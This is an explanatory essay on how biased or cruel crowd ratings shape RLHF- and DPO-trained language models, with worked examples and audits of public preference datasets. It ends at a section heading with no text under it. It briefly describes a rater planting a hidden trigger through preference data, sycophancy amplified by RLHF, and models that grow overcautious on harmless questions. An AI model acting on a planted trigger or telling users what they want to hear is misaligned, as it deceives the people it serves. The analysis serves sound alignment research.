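# Bias and cruelty in crowd-sourced feedback for language models, and whether selecting the raters helps

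## How human preferences train a language model, and who supplies them

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. The model can then continue a passage in the style of a patient teacher or a forum bully, depending on the text that comes before. Turning it into an assistant takes further training, part of which relies on people's opinions. Someone reads two replies to the same request and records which is better. The best-known way to use these records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a predictor of human preferences and then train the language model to produce replies that the predictor scores highly.

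Developers rely on people's opinions because nobody has managed to write a formula for a good reply, but most readers can pick the better of two. A reader who enjoys sneering at immigrants may choose a reply that sneers at them, and in the data that choice looks like any other. The damage these choices do depends on how training turns them into behaviour and on who makes them.

### From recorded choices to a trained model

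*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The team started with GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, and trained it a little further on example replies that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts. They then sampled several replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and raters ranked the replies from best to worst. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which are two replies to the same prompt with a record of which one the rater preferred. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score.

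The last step needed no human labels. The language model generated replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Raters therefore never read most of the replies that shape the final model. Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh judgements of the improved model's replies.

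To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the assumption behind it: every item has a hidden strength, and people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

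Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If two replies have equal scores, raters are expected to pick each one half the time. If one reply leads by one point, they are expected to pick it 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88%. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer the sneering reply, the best-fitting scores therefore put it about 0.85 points ahead.

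The reward model learns to predict which reply its raters would pick and how reliably they would pick it. The calculation doesn't account for who the raters were or whether they were right. Only the difference between scores matters, so no particular score marks a reply as acceptable. Lambert notes that the chosen reply is often just the better of those on offer, which means it may still be nasty. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers on human feedback and found that most collection schemes don't let raters vote for "neither". They suspect that this omission matters most when raters are judging harm.

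If a developer pushed the language model towards high scores without limit, it would drift into text on which the reward model's scores mean little. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The ideal solution has a simple form:

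new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The size of β determines how much a modest preference among raters changes the model's replies. Suppose that the starting model produces one sneering reply for every 10,000 civil ones, and that 70% of raters prefer the sneer. With β at 1, the trained model produces about one sneer for every 4,300 civil replies. With β at 0.1, it produces roughly one for every two. Real training only approximates this ideal, and a reward model also scores many other features of a reply, but the calculation shows how a modest preference can make a rare kind of reply common.

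Rafailov and colleagues used that expression to develop direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of each preferred reply relative to the rejected one. DPO has the same objective and makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so a prejudiced choice in the data still affects the model.

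### Who supplies the choices

The most open feedback comes from votes on forum posts, which people cast for other purposes. Researchers collect these votes and treat the more popular reply as the preferred one. Kirk and colleagues found several papers that used Reddit or Stack Overflow in roughly this way, and they point out that the forum's users become raters without knowing it. Someone who upvotes a put-down on Reddit is reacting to another person's joke by that forum's manners, so the vote is weak evidence of how they think an assistant should speak to a stranger.

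Chatbot users who rate replies know that they are judging a chatbot. Lambert describes common ways to collect their feedback: thumbs up and thumbs down under a reply, two versions of a ChatGPT answer side by side, and Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. Depending on the product, companies may train on this feedback or use it only to compare models. Unpaid volunteers who label replies give the task more deliberate attention than passing users do, though an open volunteer project still accepts anyone who offers. Lambert lists how volunteers' labels compare with those of professionals as an open question.

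Published research usually relies on paid crowdworkers as raters. Of the 50 papers in Kirk and colleagues' review that used feedback to steer large language models, almost all hired crowdworkers for training, evaluation or both, through services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI. At least 13 papers also relied on their own authors for some of the work, from writing prompts to judging the results. Paying raters lets a developer give them instructions and turn people away. OpenAI did both for InstructGPT, hiring 40 contractors who had performed well on a screening test. These contractors were a curated pool, meaning a set of raters whom a developer admits by a deliberate test, quota or invitation. Invited experts are an even narrower pool, and developers use them for judgements that require training, as in safety labelling or mental health.

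With AI feedback, a language model judges the individual replies instead of a person, usually following written principles. The developer picks both the model and the principles. Developers use AI feedback largely because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars a prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent.

The experiments in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) used RLHFlow, an open mix that combines nearly all of these sources into one training set of about 796,000 samples. Reddit supplied 93,301 of these, and Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness data supplied 115,396. Another 26,874, about 3%, were expert-annotated safety comparisons. GPT-4 labelled the largest part, the 340,025 samples of UltraFeedback. A reward model trained on the mix fits every sample with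 the same formula, whether it came from a forum or an expert.

It is harder to establish what the leading companies do now. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, that the balance between human and AI labels is unknown outside the companies, and that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. This makes public datasets that describe their raters more valuable. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) singles out PRISM, in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries conversed with 21 language models and gave their demographic details along with their preferences.

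### Four meanings of "bias"

Discussions of feedback use the word "bias" for at least four different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A rater's prejudice is a lasting attitude. Someone who thinks women make poor engineers reads both replies carefully, prefers the one that agrees with that view, and would make the same choice tomorrow.

A careless rater, unlike a prejudiced one, clicks the left-hand reply because it is late at night and the job pays by the item. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe this incentive to cut corners in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and add that some workers now use a chatbot to do the task. Random clicks pull the recorded preference towards fifty-fifty and so shrink the gap between the two replies' scores, whereas prejudice shifts the scores in a consistent direction.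 Careless mistakes can shift scores this way too when many raters make the same one, such as favouring evasive replies because they look safe.

Measuring agreement between raters would help a little. Casper and colleagues report rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known projects, for agreement among raters or between raters and researchers. Disagreement on that scale could come from inattention or from sincere differences in values, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers.

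Pool skew is a systematic difference between the raters as a group and the people whom the model will affect. It can occur without any bad raters. A pool of attentive, fair-minded graduates in their twenties may miss what an elderly widower or a member of a religious minority would find demeaning.

A finished model is socially biased if it treats or describes people worse because of the group they belong to. Raters can cause this bias, but so can the internet text used in the first stage of training, and Casper and colleagues note that biases from that text can persist through RLHF. A biased model is therefore weak evidence of biased raters, unless someone has compared it with the same model before the feedback or with an otherwise identical model trained on other people's feedback.

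Statisticians also use "bias" for any error that runs consistently in one direction. Lambert uses this sense in his rule of thumb that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels the reverse. The rule is sensible for ordinary quality judgements, but it can't be relied on for a crowd whose members share a prejudice, because their errors run in one direction.

Cruel content mocks, demeans or hurts a person or group, or approves of doing so. It is hard to measure because recognising it often requires knowing who is speaking to whom. Researchers mostly measure toxicity instead, by having people or an automatic classifier rate how rude, hateful or abusive a text is. But a paragraph explaining why a disabled child is a burden can be cruel without using a rude word, and friends may swear at each other with affection. A lower toxicity score therefore shows less rudeness, but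 is only indirect evidence of less contempt. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests for stereotypes. They also cite research in which efforts to reduce toxicity made models worse at handling text from under-represented groups, because the training data associated those groups with abuse.

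### The worry as Casper and colleagues set it out

By 2023 many researchers and product teams knew of these weaknesses, but few had written them down systematically. Casper and colleagues did so in a long survey, and three of the problems they list concern the raters: developers struggle to select representative people and get good feedback from them, some raters hold harmful opinions, and a single rater can deliberately corrupt the data.

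OpenAI reported that roughly half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. Anthropic reported that its raters were 68% white, hired from an initial pool that was 82% white. Two studies found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. The survey calls the exact cause of that shift unclear, but notes that OpenAI introduced a selection effect by deliberately choosing raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers.

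The evidence on raters with harmful opinions was thinner. The survey reasonably states that people do not always have ethical views, then discusses sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. Work from 2022 had shown that RLHF does not eliminate sycophancy and sometimes amplifies it, which would make a prejudiced rater's influence worse. But the entry does not estimate how many such raters there are or cite a model whose cruelty anyone had traced to them.

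The evidence that raters could deliberately corrupt a model was indirect. Anthropic had let its raters talk with the model about anything they liked, so a malicious rater could have planted a hidden trigger by rewarding harmful replies whenever a certain phrase appeared. Similar attacks had worked with very few examples when researchers trained models on written instructions, but according to the survey, it was unclear whether they would work through preference data.

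Casper and colleagues label all three problems "tractable", meaning that better methods within RLHF could address them. They reserve "fundamental" for problems that would need a different approach. A related one is that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and when raters disagree, the majority wins. They also expect cost to push companies towards free data from their own users, which may bring prejudice and sabotage with it. In the survey, careful selection of raters is both an obvious remedy for harmful opinions and, in OpenAI's case, part of the evidence about political bias.

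The survey made the concern credible but did not measure the extent of the problem. Does open feedback teach language models to be prejudiced or cruel? If so, does selecting the raters reduce the harm?

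## What theory predicts when good and bad raters are pooled

Suppose someone with a stammer asks a chatbot how to prepare for a job interview, and raters choose between a kind reply and one that mocks the stammer. 70% of the raters are fair-minded and choose the kind reply with probability 0.8, since they sometimes hurry or misread. The other 30% enjoy the mockery and choose the kind reply with probability 0.1. With these invented numbers, we can work out what training on this crowd's choices would do.

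Suppose 70% of raters are fair-minded and choose a kind reply over a mocking one 80% of the time, while the other 30% are prejudiced and choose the kind reply only 10% of the time. The kind reply then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36 points above the mocking reply's. Fair-minded raters alone would have produced a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the prejudiced minority has removed about three-quarters of it. If prejudiced raters made up more than about 43% of the pool, the mocking reply would score higher. They can outweigh a fair-minded majority because they choose their favourite 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the fair-minded raters.

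Ideally, training then multiplies the odds of a kind reply over a mocking one by exp(gap/β), where β is again the penalty for leaving the starting model. With β at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the factor is about 2 for the mixed pool and 16 for the fair-minded raters alone. A model that initially gave the two replies equally often would mock the user 33% of the time after training on feedback from the mixed pool, and 6% of the time with feedback from only the fair-minded raters.

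With β at 0.1, the default, the mixed pool's factor rises to 38 and mockery becomes rare. But if half the raters were prejudiced, the same setting would produce mockery 88% of the time.

### What a screening test changes

Suppose that 1,000 people with this mixture of attitudes apply to be raters, and the developer sets a test that 95% of the fair-minded applicants and 20% of the prejudiced ones pass. The developer admits 665 fair-minded raters and 60 prejudiced ones, so prejudiced raters make up 8% of the pool. The gap rises to 1.06 and the factor to about 8.

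| Raters in the pool | Kind reply chosen | Score gap | Factor at β = 0.5 | Mockery after training, from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-minded only | 80% | 1.39 | 16 | 6% |
| 8% prejudiced (after the test) | 74% | 1.06 | 8.3 | 11% |
| 30% prejudiced (no test) | 59% | 0.36 | 2.1 | 33% |
| 50% prejudiced | 45% | −0.20 | 0.67 | 60% |

So a test that a fifth of prejudiced applicants pass can still recover about two-thirds of the lost gap. This depends on prejudiced applicants failing far more often than others. If they could guess the expected answers and 60% of them passed, the factor would be only about 3.5.

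A test can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Suppose that speakers of a certain dialect are 20% of the population, and that the test relies on standard written English, so only 40% of these speakers pass, compared with 80% of everyone else. Their share of the pool falls to 0.08/0.72, or 11%. The loss matters most for replies that only they would recognise as insulting. If a reply mocks the dialect, its speakers might choose the kind alternative with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.45. The kind reply then wins 54% of comparisons without the test but exactly 50% with it, so the reward model would not learn to favour it. A test that protects people who stammer could therefore still expose speakers of the dialect to insults.

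### Why random errors average out and shared prejudices do not

If people who click at random replace the 30% of raters who are prejudiced, the kind reply wins 71% of comparisons and the factor is about 6. Even if 90% of the pool clicked at random, the kind reply would win 53% of the time. A developer could miss such a small lead in 100 comparisons, because chance typically moves the result by five percentage points. In 10,000 comparisons, chance typically moves it by half a point.

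Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) quantify the effect of this kind of error in *Provably Robust DPO*. They assume that each recorded preference has the same probability ε, below one half, of being reversed. They correct the DPO training objective for these reversals and prove that the bound on the remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of preference pairs. The reversals multiply the bound by 1/(1 − 2ε). The multiplier is 1.25 if 10% of labels are wrong and 2.5 if 30% are wrong, and a developer could offset the latter with about six times as much data. The proof assumes that the developer knows ε and that labels are equally likely to be wrong whatever their subject, whether a stammer or a recipe.

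Prejudice violates that second assumption. The raters who mock the stammer may judge recipes well, but they all err in the same direction on the stammer. Collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of how often the kind reply wins, which is 59% of the time.

Giving each pair to several raters and recording the majority's choice does not necessarily help either, because it strengthens whichever view already prevails. With panels of eleven drawn from the original pool, the kind reply's share of wins rises from 59% to 73%. If half the raters are prejudiced, panels of the same size reduce it from 45% to 37%.

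*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that statisticians often model differences between raters by giving each one a number for how closely their choices follow a shared ranking of the replies. This works for careless raters, who get a low number, but not for someone who reliably prefers mocking replies. That person is following a different ranking, which no positive number can represent.

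In practice, raters' errors are rarely as independent as the reassuring proofs require. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, found that men rated the same replies as 18% less toxic than women did. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in raters' state while they work systematically distort their labels.

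Inconsistent raters can skew pooled ratings in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the more and less consistent halves of the raters in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm judgements. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. When there were few raters per prompt, removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have used a questionnaire to identify these raters in advance. It is not known whether removing them produces a better reward model.

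### What a vote leaves out

Suppose a chatbot's joke about people who never went to university mildly amuses 60% of raters and hurts the other 40%. If we count the amusement as +1 and the hurt as −10, the joke's average effect is −3.4. But if each rater picks the reply they prefer, the joke beats a plain answer by 60 to 40 and earns a higher score. The data would be the same if the hurt were −1,000.

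Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a less obviously unkind example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most users gain a little, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college, even though nobody involved is prejudiced or careless.

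Votes don't record how strongly people prefer one reply to another, even when they agree on which is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would choose a correctly spelled reply over the same reply with an obvious misspelling, and accurate health information over dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model would therefore treat the two improvements as equally large. They instead ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and raters reported that each took only about 6–10% longer than an ordinary choice. However, they were trying to capture one developer's priorities across many prompts and did not address disagreement between people.

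When people do disagree, measuring the intensity of their preferences would give proper weight to the 40% whom the joke hurts, but a rater who hates immigrants can also report a strong preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn more generally that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Reward models as an election

With two replies, a fitted reward model gives the higher score to the one that wins more often. With three or more, the ranking depends on how the comparisons are combined. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting one reward function to a mixed group of raters ranks the replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average success against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can take any values.

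Borda count can favor the mocking reply more than a straight vote does. Suppose that prejudiced raters make up 40% of the pool, and that the raters also consider a third reply to the person with the stammer, a curt refusal to help. Fair-minded raters choose the kind reply over the refusal 97% of the time, and the mocking reply over the refusal 90% of the time because it contains some usable advice. Prejudiced raters choose the kind reply over the refusal only 25% of the time because they find it preachy, but they choose the mocking reply over the refusal 75% of the time.

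| | Against the kind reply | Against the mocking reply | Against the refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind reply wins | – | 52% | 68% | 60% |
| Mocking reply wins | 48% | – | 84% | 66% |

The kind reply wins every head-to-head comparison, but the mocking reply still gets the highest score. Including the refusal lowers the share of prejudiced raters needed for this from 43% to about 34%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failing of Borda count that RLHF inherits. The survey also notes that the analogy with elections is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce endless replies and changes as developers train it.

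Raters may also gain by voting dishonestly. In this example, prejudiced raters could lower the kind reply's score further by choosing the refusal over it every time, whatever they really thought. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that remove this incentive, assuming that people's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of a reply. One such rule draws a person at random and follows their preferences. It rewards honesty, but in the original pool it would let a prejudiced rater decide 30% of the time. The paper also derives rules that maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. Such a limit could block the joke about university, provided the developer had recorded whom it hurts and how badly.

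Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing who the raters are. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply, and the developer trains towards the bottom of the range, so a reply that delights some people and appals others would score poorly. They tested the idea on data that mixed two sets of instructions, one asking raters to reward helpfulness and the other harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. Using the bottom of the range reduced this to 13%, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The disagreement in that test came from the instructions, so the result only suggests that the method might help when disagreement comes from prejudice.

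### How much satisfaction can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how badly these methods can serve the people who supply the comparisons. They define distortion as the highest average satisfaction that any permitted model could give a population, divided by the average that the trained model gives it, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that people may get, on average, only half the satisfaction they could have had.

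They assume that each person privately values every reply between 0 and 1 and chooses between replies by applying a Bradley-Terry formula to those values. Everyone's choices follow their values with the same sharpness, k (written as β in their paper, but unrelated to the penalty β above). At k = 4.6, a person picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 in 99% of comparisons.

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

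(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

when there are many possible replies, however many people take part. At k = 4.6 this is about 2.34. The proof describes a population in which a small minority cares intensely about one reply while everyone else slightly prefers the alternatives. The groups' sizes balance so that every comparison comes out fifty-fifty, and no method can tell from the data which reply matters so much.

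RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, their distortion is at most the square of that bound, about 5.5 at k = 4.6, and for large k it can reach at least roughly k. When the model must stay close to the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound in both settings. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat on average in head-to-head votes.

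The exponential result relies on a contrived case in which one reply dominates the comparisons although the starting model almost never produces it, so it is not a forecast. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared replies come from the starting model.

A deeper problem with applying distortion to cruelty is that distortion counts everyone's satisfaction equally, including the pleasure that prejudiced raters take in mocking a stammer. Low distortion means that a model serves its population's tastes well, so if enough people enjoyed the mockery, a model with a perfect distortion of 1 could still produce it.

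*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal guarantee to every group that a developer names in advance, by letting the model answer different groups differently. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the method reduced the worst-served group's average distortion to 1.08, from 1.28 under Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case because one person's choice doesn't hurt anyone else. But if the same approach were applied to the mocking reply, it could keep the mockery out of conversations with people who stammer while still supplying it to people who enjoy it.

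### The missing number

All these predictions depend on how many raters are prejudiced, how consistently they choose, and on which prompts. Theory cannot supply those figures, and anonymous votes may not reveal them. A crowd with 30% prejudiced raters chooses the kind reply 59% of the time. A crowd in which 30% are fair-minded and 70% click at random does the same, as does one in which everybody leans slightly towards kindness. If each person judges only one pair, the three crowds leave identical records, but a test for prejudice would help only with the first. To tell the crowds apart, researchers need repeated judgements from the same people, or a close reading of what they chose.

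## What audits find in public preference datasets

Anyone can download a public preference dataset and see which replies raters preferred. If a preferred reply is nasty, whether the rater chose badly depends on the rejected reply. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a Muslim colleague, and the two replies are a sneer and a harmless joke about office coffee. A rater who picks the sneer has chosen the worse reply, and training on that pair teaches a reward model to score sneers above harmless jokes. If both replies are sneers and the rater picks the milder one, the rater has done nothing wrong. That pair teaches the reward model to score a mild sneer above a vicious one, but not how to score a sneer against a harmless joke.

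A pair of bad replies can still harm a model, because developers often train it to imitate the preferred replies as well as to favor them over the rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, trained the model to imitate the preferred replies before applying DPO. If both replies in a pair sneer, imitating the milder one teaches the model to sneer.

### Votes on forum posts

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic turned millions of forum votes into preference pairs, which they used to train reward models before training them further on a much smaller amount of purpose-made feedback. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number. They added a point if the questioner had accepted the answer, and gave answers with negative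 votes a score of −1. Two answers to the same question made a pair if their scores differed, which produced 5.8 million training pairs. For example, answers with two and three upvotes tied, while an answer with ten beat both.

The team took another 1.1 million pairs of comments from Reddit, each pair from the same point in a discussion, and treated the comment with more upvotes as better. They used only the subreddits (topic forums) that they believed had the best data, such as AskHistorians, changemyview and personalfinance. Choosing forums is a crude way of choosing raters, since each forum has its own regulars and moderators. But the list also included Showerthoughts and gaming, where people mostly go to be entertained. The team left out AmItheAsshole, where users judge one another's behaviour, because it overlapped with one of their tests.

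The resulting reward models needed less purpose-made feedback to do well. However, learning to label each reply as good or bad helped them more than learning the forum's ranking. Askell and colleagues suspected that models often had to unlearn such rankings later, as we would expect if forum users and the developers' raters want different things.

A comment can also score higher because it was posted first and more people saw it. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits. It includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later, so a head start can't explain its lead. But a witty put-down posted an hour after a helpful answer could still outscore it and enter the dataset as the preferred reply.

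*Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) examined what Reddit voters reward. The sample was 16,000 comments from 80 popular subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all with scores in the top 5% for their subreddit. GPT-4o named up to three qualities that might explain each comment's success. It described 7,752 comments as relatable and 6,785 as humorous. In the 2022 sample, voters in every subreddit except one for legal advice rewarded humour.

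The team also compared high-scoring and low-scoring comments, using automatic ratings of how supportive, agreeable and polite they were. Among subreddits with a statistically significant result, more considerate comments were less likely to reach the top in 76% in 2016 and 82% in 2022. By contrast, in an earlier survey, considerate behaviour was the quality Reddit's moderators most often wanted to encourage. Still, the results are better evidence that voters neglect kindness than that they enjoy cruelty, since a comment such as a dry joke can be neither supportive nor especially polite without being cruel.

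Some of the winning comments were cruel. GPT-4o judged that 135 of the 16,000 did not deserve their votes. The researchers sorted its explanations and found that 58 concerned offensive or derogatory language and 25 concerned personal attacks or harassment, together about 0.5% of the sample. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-4o could have labelled a cruel joke as humour. The sample also left out comments that moderators had removed and subreddits that Reddit had banned.

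Some forums supply much better training data than others. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a project by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, trained the same seven-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. It then measured how often each version picked the preferred reply on several benchmarks, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Source of the votes | Choices by Arena visitors | RMB, labelled by GPT-4 with human checks | RewardBench, covering chat, reasoning and safety |
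|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 76.7% | 84.4% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.5% | 77.0% |

The model trained on Reddit votes predicted the choices of Arena's visitors only slightly better than chance. Wang and colleagues think Stack Exchange did best because of its stricter quality control. To check this, they discarded pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters. This improved Quora's results on every benchmark but helped much less for Stack Exchange. The subject of the posts mattered little, since votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone worked about as well as votes from the whole network.

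The team then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. As they trained on more pairs, the models got steadily better at spotting replies with planted errors, and the largest also improved at judging mathematics and code. None got better at predicting which reply people or GPT-4 would prefer in open-ended conversation. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style, because people and GPT-4 favoured longer replies with more formatting, while the models gradually learned to rely less on length and formatting.

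The safety results are more relevant to cruelty. With no training beyond forum votes, the two larger models picked the safe reply in over 90% of RewardBench's safety comparisons. Late in training the models became overcautious and did worse on harmless questions that sound dangerous. So votes from a well-moderated forum don't necessarily teach a model to favour harmful replies. But a model could learn to refuse dangerous requests and still prefer a sneering reply to a courteous one, and these tests would do little to detect that.

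### Volunteers

OpenAssistant, an open project to build a free alternative to ChatGPT, asked volunteers to write prompts and replies and to rank one another's work. More than 13,500 people took part. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that the annotators' median age was 26 and that 89.1% of them identified as male.

The project gave volunteers written guidelines and asked them to label messages for problems such as spam, hate speech and toxicity. Moderators could delete messages, and an automatic classifier rated the deleted messages as more toxic than the ones they kept, so moderation seems to have removed some of the worst text. But it did not correct the skew in the volunteer pool, because the same volunteers still ranked the remaining messages.

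### Paid crowdworkers

Researchers have looked more closely at the helpful-and-harmless dataset, which Anthropic built with paid crowdworkers and released in 2022. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 200 models had been trained on it by 2024.

For about 73% of Anthropic's dataset, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful reply. For the rest, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one, so the other became the preferred reply. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to encourage variety. Some crowdworkers asked about bestiality and violent crime, while others asked about farts or what the model would write in alphabet soup, and the dataset gives all of these equal weight.

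*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-turbo to label both final replies in each of the 160,800 pairs. The model labelled 1.3% of the preferred replies and 2.4% of the rejected ones as discriminatory. It labelled 94% of the preferred replies and 90% of the rejected ones as harmless. The crowdworkers as a group therefore rejected discriminatory replies more often than they preferred them.

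However, these totals are not enough to calculate how often a discriminatory reply beat a non-discriminatory one. About 2,100 of the preferred replies were discriminatory. If all of them had beaten non-discriminatory replies, discriminatory replies would have won 35% of the pairs with one reply of each kind. That is close to the 41% that the mocking reply won in the invented crowd with 30% prejudiced raters. But if 1,600 of the 2,100 had beaten other discriminatory replies, the figure would be 18%. Both cases produce the same totals, so judging whether the crowd was prejudiced requires counting each kind of pair, not just the replies.

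Word counts agree with the SEAL labels and have the same limitation. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision* reports that harmful words were more common in the rejected replies of this human-labelled dataset, but more common in the preferred replies of datasets labelled by AI, though it notes that the counts were small. A reply may quote a slur to explain why it is offensive, so a harmful word in a preferred reply does not show that the labeller approved of it.

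Crowdworkers often had to choose between two similar replies. GPT-4-turbo gave both replies the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Yes-or-no labels can miss real differences, but Revel and colleagues also read pairs themselves and often couldn't tell the replies apart. In one pair, a user who wants to put bullet holes in a Chinese flag asks whether this could lead to jail. One reply tells the user to stop asking questions about the United States government. The other begins with "Sure" and then suggests another form of self-expression. A rater's choice between these replies is very weak evidence of the rater's values.

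Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, found another sign of noise. They trained a small model on some of the human labels, used it to relabel other pairs, and kept the pairs on which it was most confident. Larger models trained on this selection were scored higher by a separate reward model than those trained on the human labels. The small model's labels may contain fewer random mistakes, though it could still have learned any prejudice that many crowdworkers shared.

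### Reading the harmless portion by hand

Chehbouni and colleagues focused on the part of the dataset where crowdworkers tried to provoke harm. They read 400 conversations to devise three categories, then sorted a random 10% of the 42,000 preferred replies by hand. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or misunderstood it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. They either did what the crowdworker asked or expressed harmful opinions about minority groups.

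The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Other careful readers might therefore arrive at noticeably different shares, but they would be unlikely to conclude that most of the preferred replies were good.

These figures are much worse than those in SEAL, where GPT-4-turbo labelled 94% of preferred replies harmless. Part of the gap comes from the choice of conversations. The provoked conversations make up only about a quarter of the dataset, so even if every other preferred reply were harmless, a 43.7% share of them would be roughly 12% of the whole, about twice the 6% that GPT-4-turbo did not label harmless. The two teams also defined harm differently. Revel and colleagues asked whether a reply was harmless to the human user, and a user who requests an insulting joke about immigrants may not be harmed by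 reading it.

The 43.7% doesn't measure the crowdworkers' cruelty either, because it combines prejudice with practical help for crimes, and the crowdworkers had set out to provoke such replies. Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that the crowdworkers chose harmful replies because the alternatives were worse. That is plausible, since most crowdworkers presumably followed their instructions. But the researchers took the crowdworkers' preferences as given and sorted only the preferred replies, so they can't establish whether the rejected replies were worse. A racist reply preferred to a polite refusal would have been counted in the same category as one preferred to something more harmful.

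The failed replies are a problem even when raters are conscientious. A rater choosing between a slur and a string of punctuation marks should choose the punctuation. A model trained on thousands of such pairs may learn to avoid harm by producing nonsense.

### From the dataset to the model

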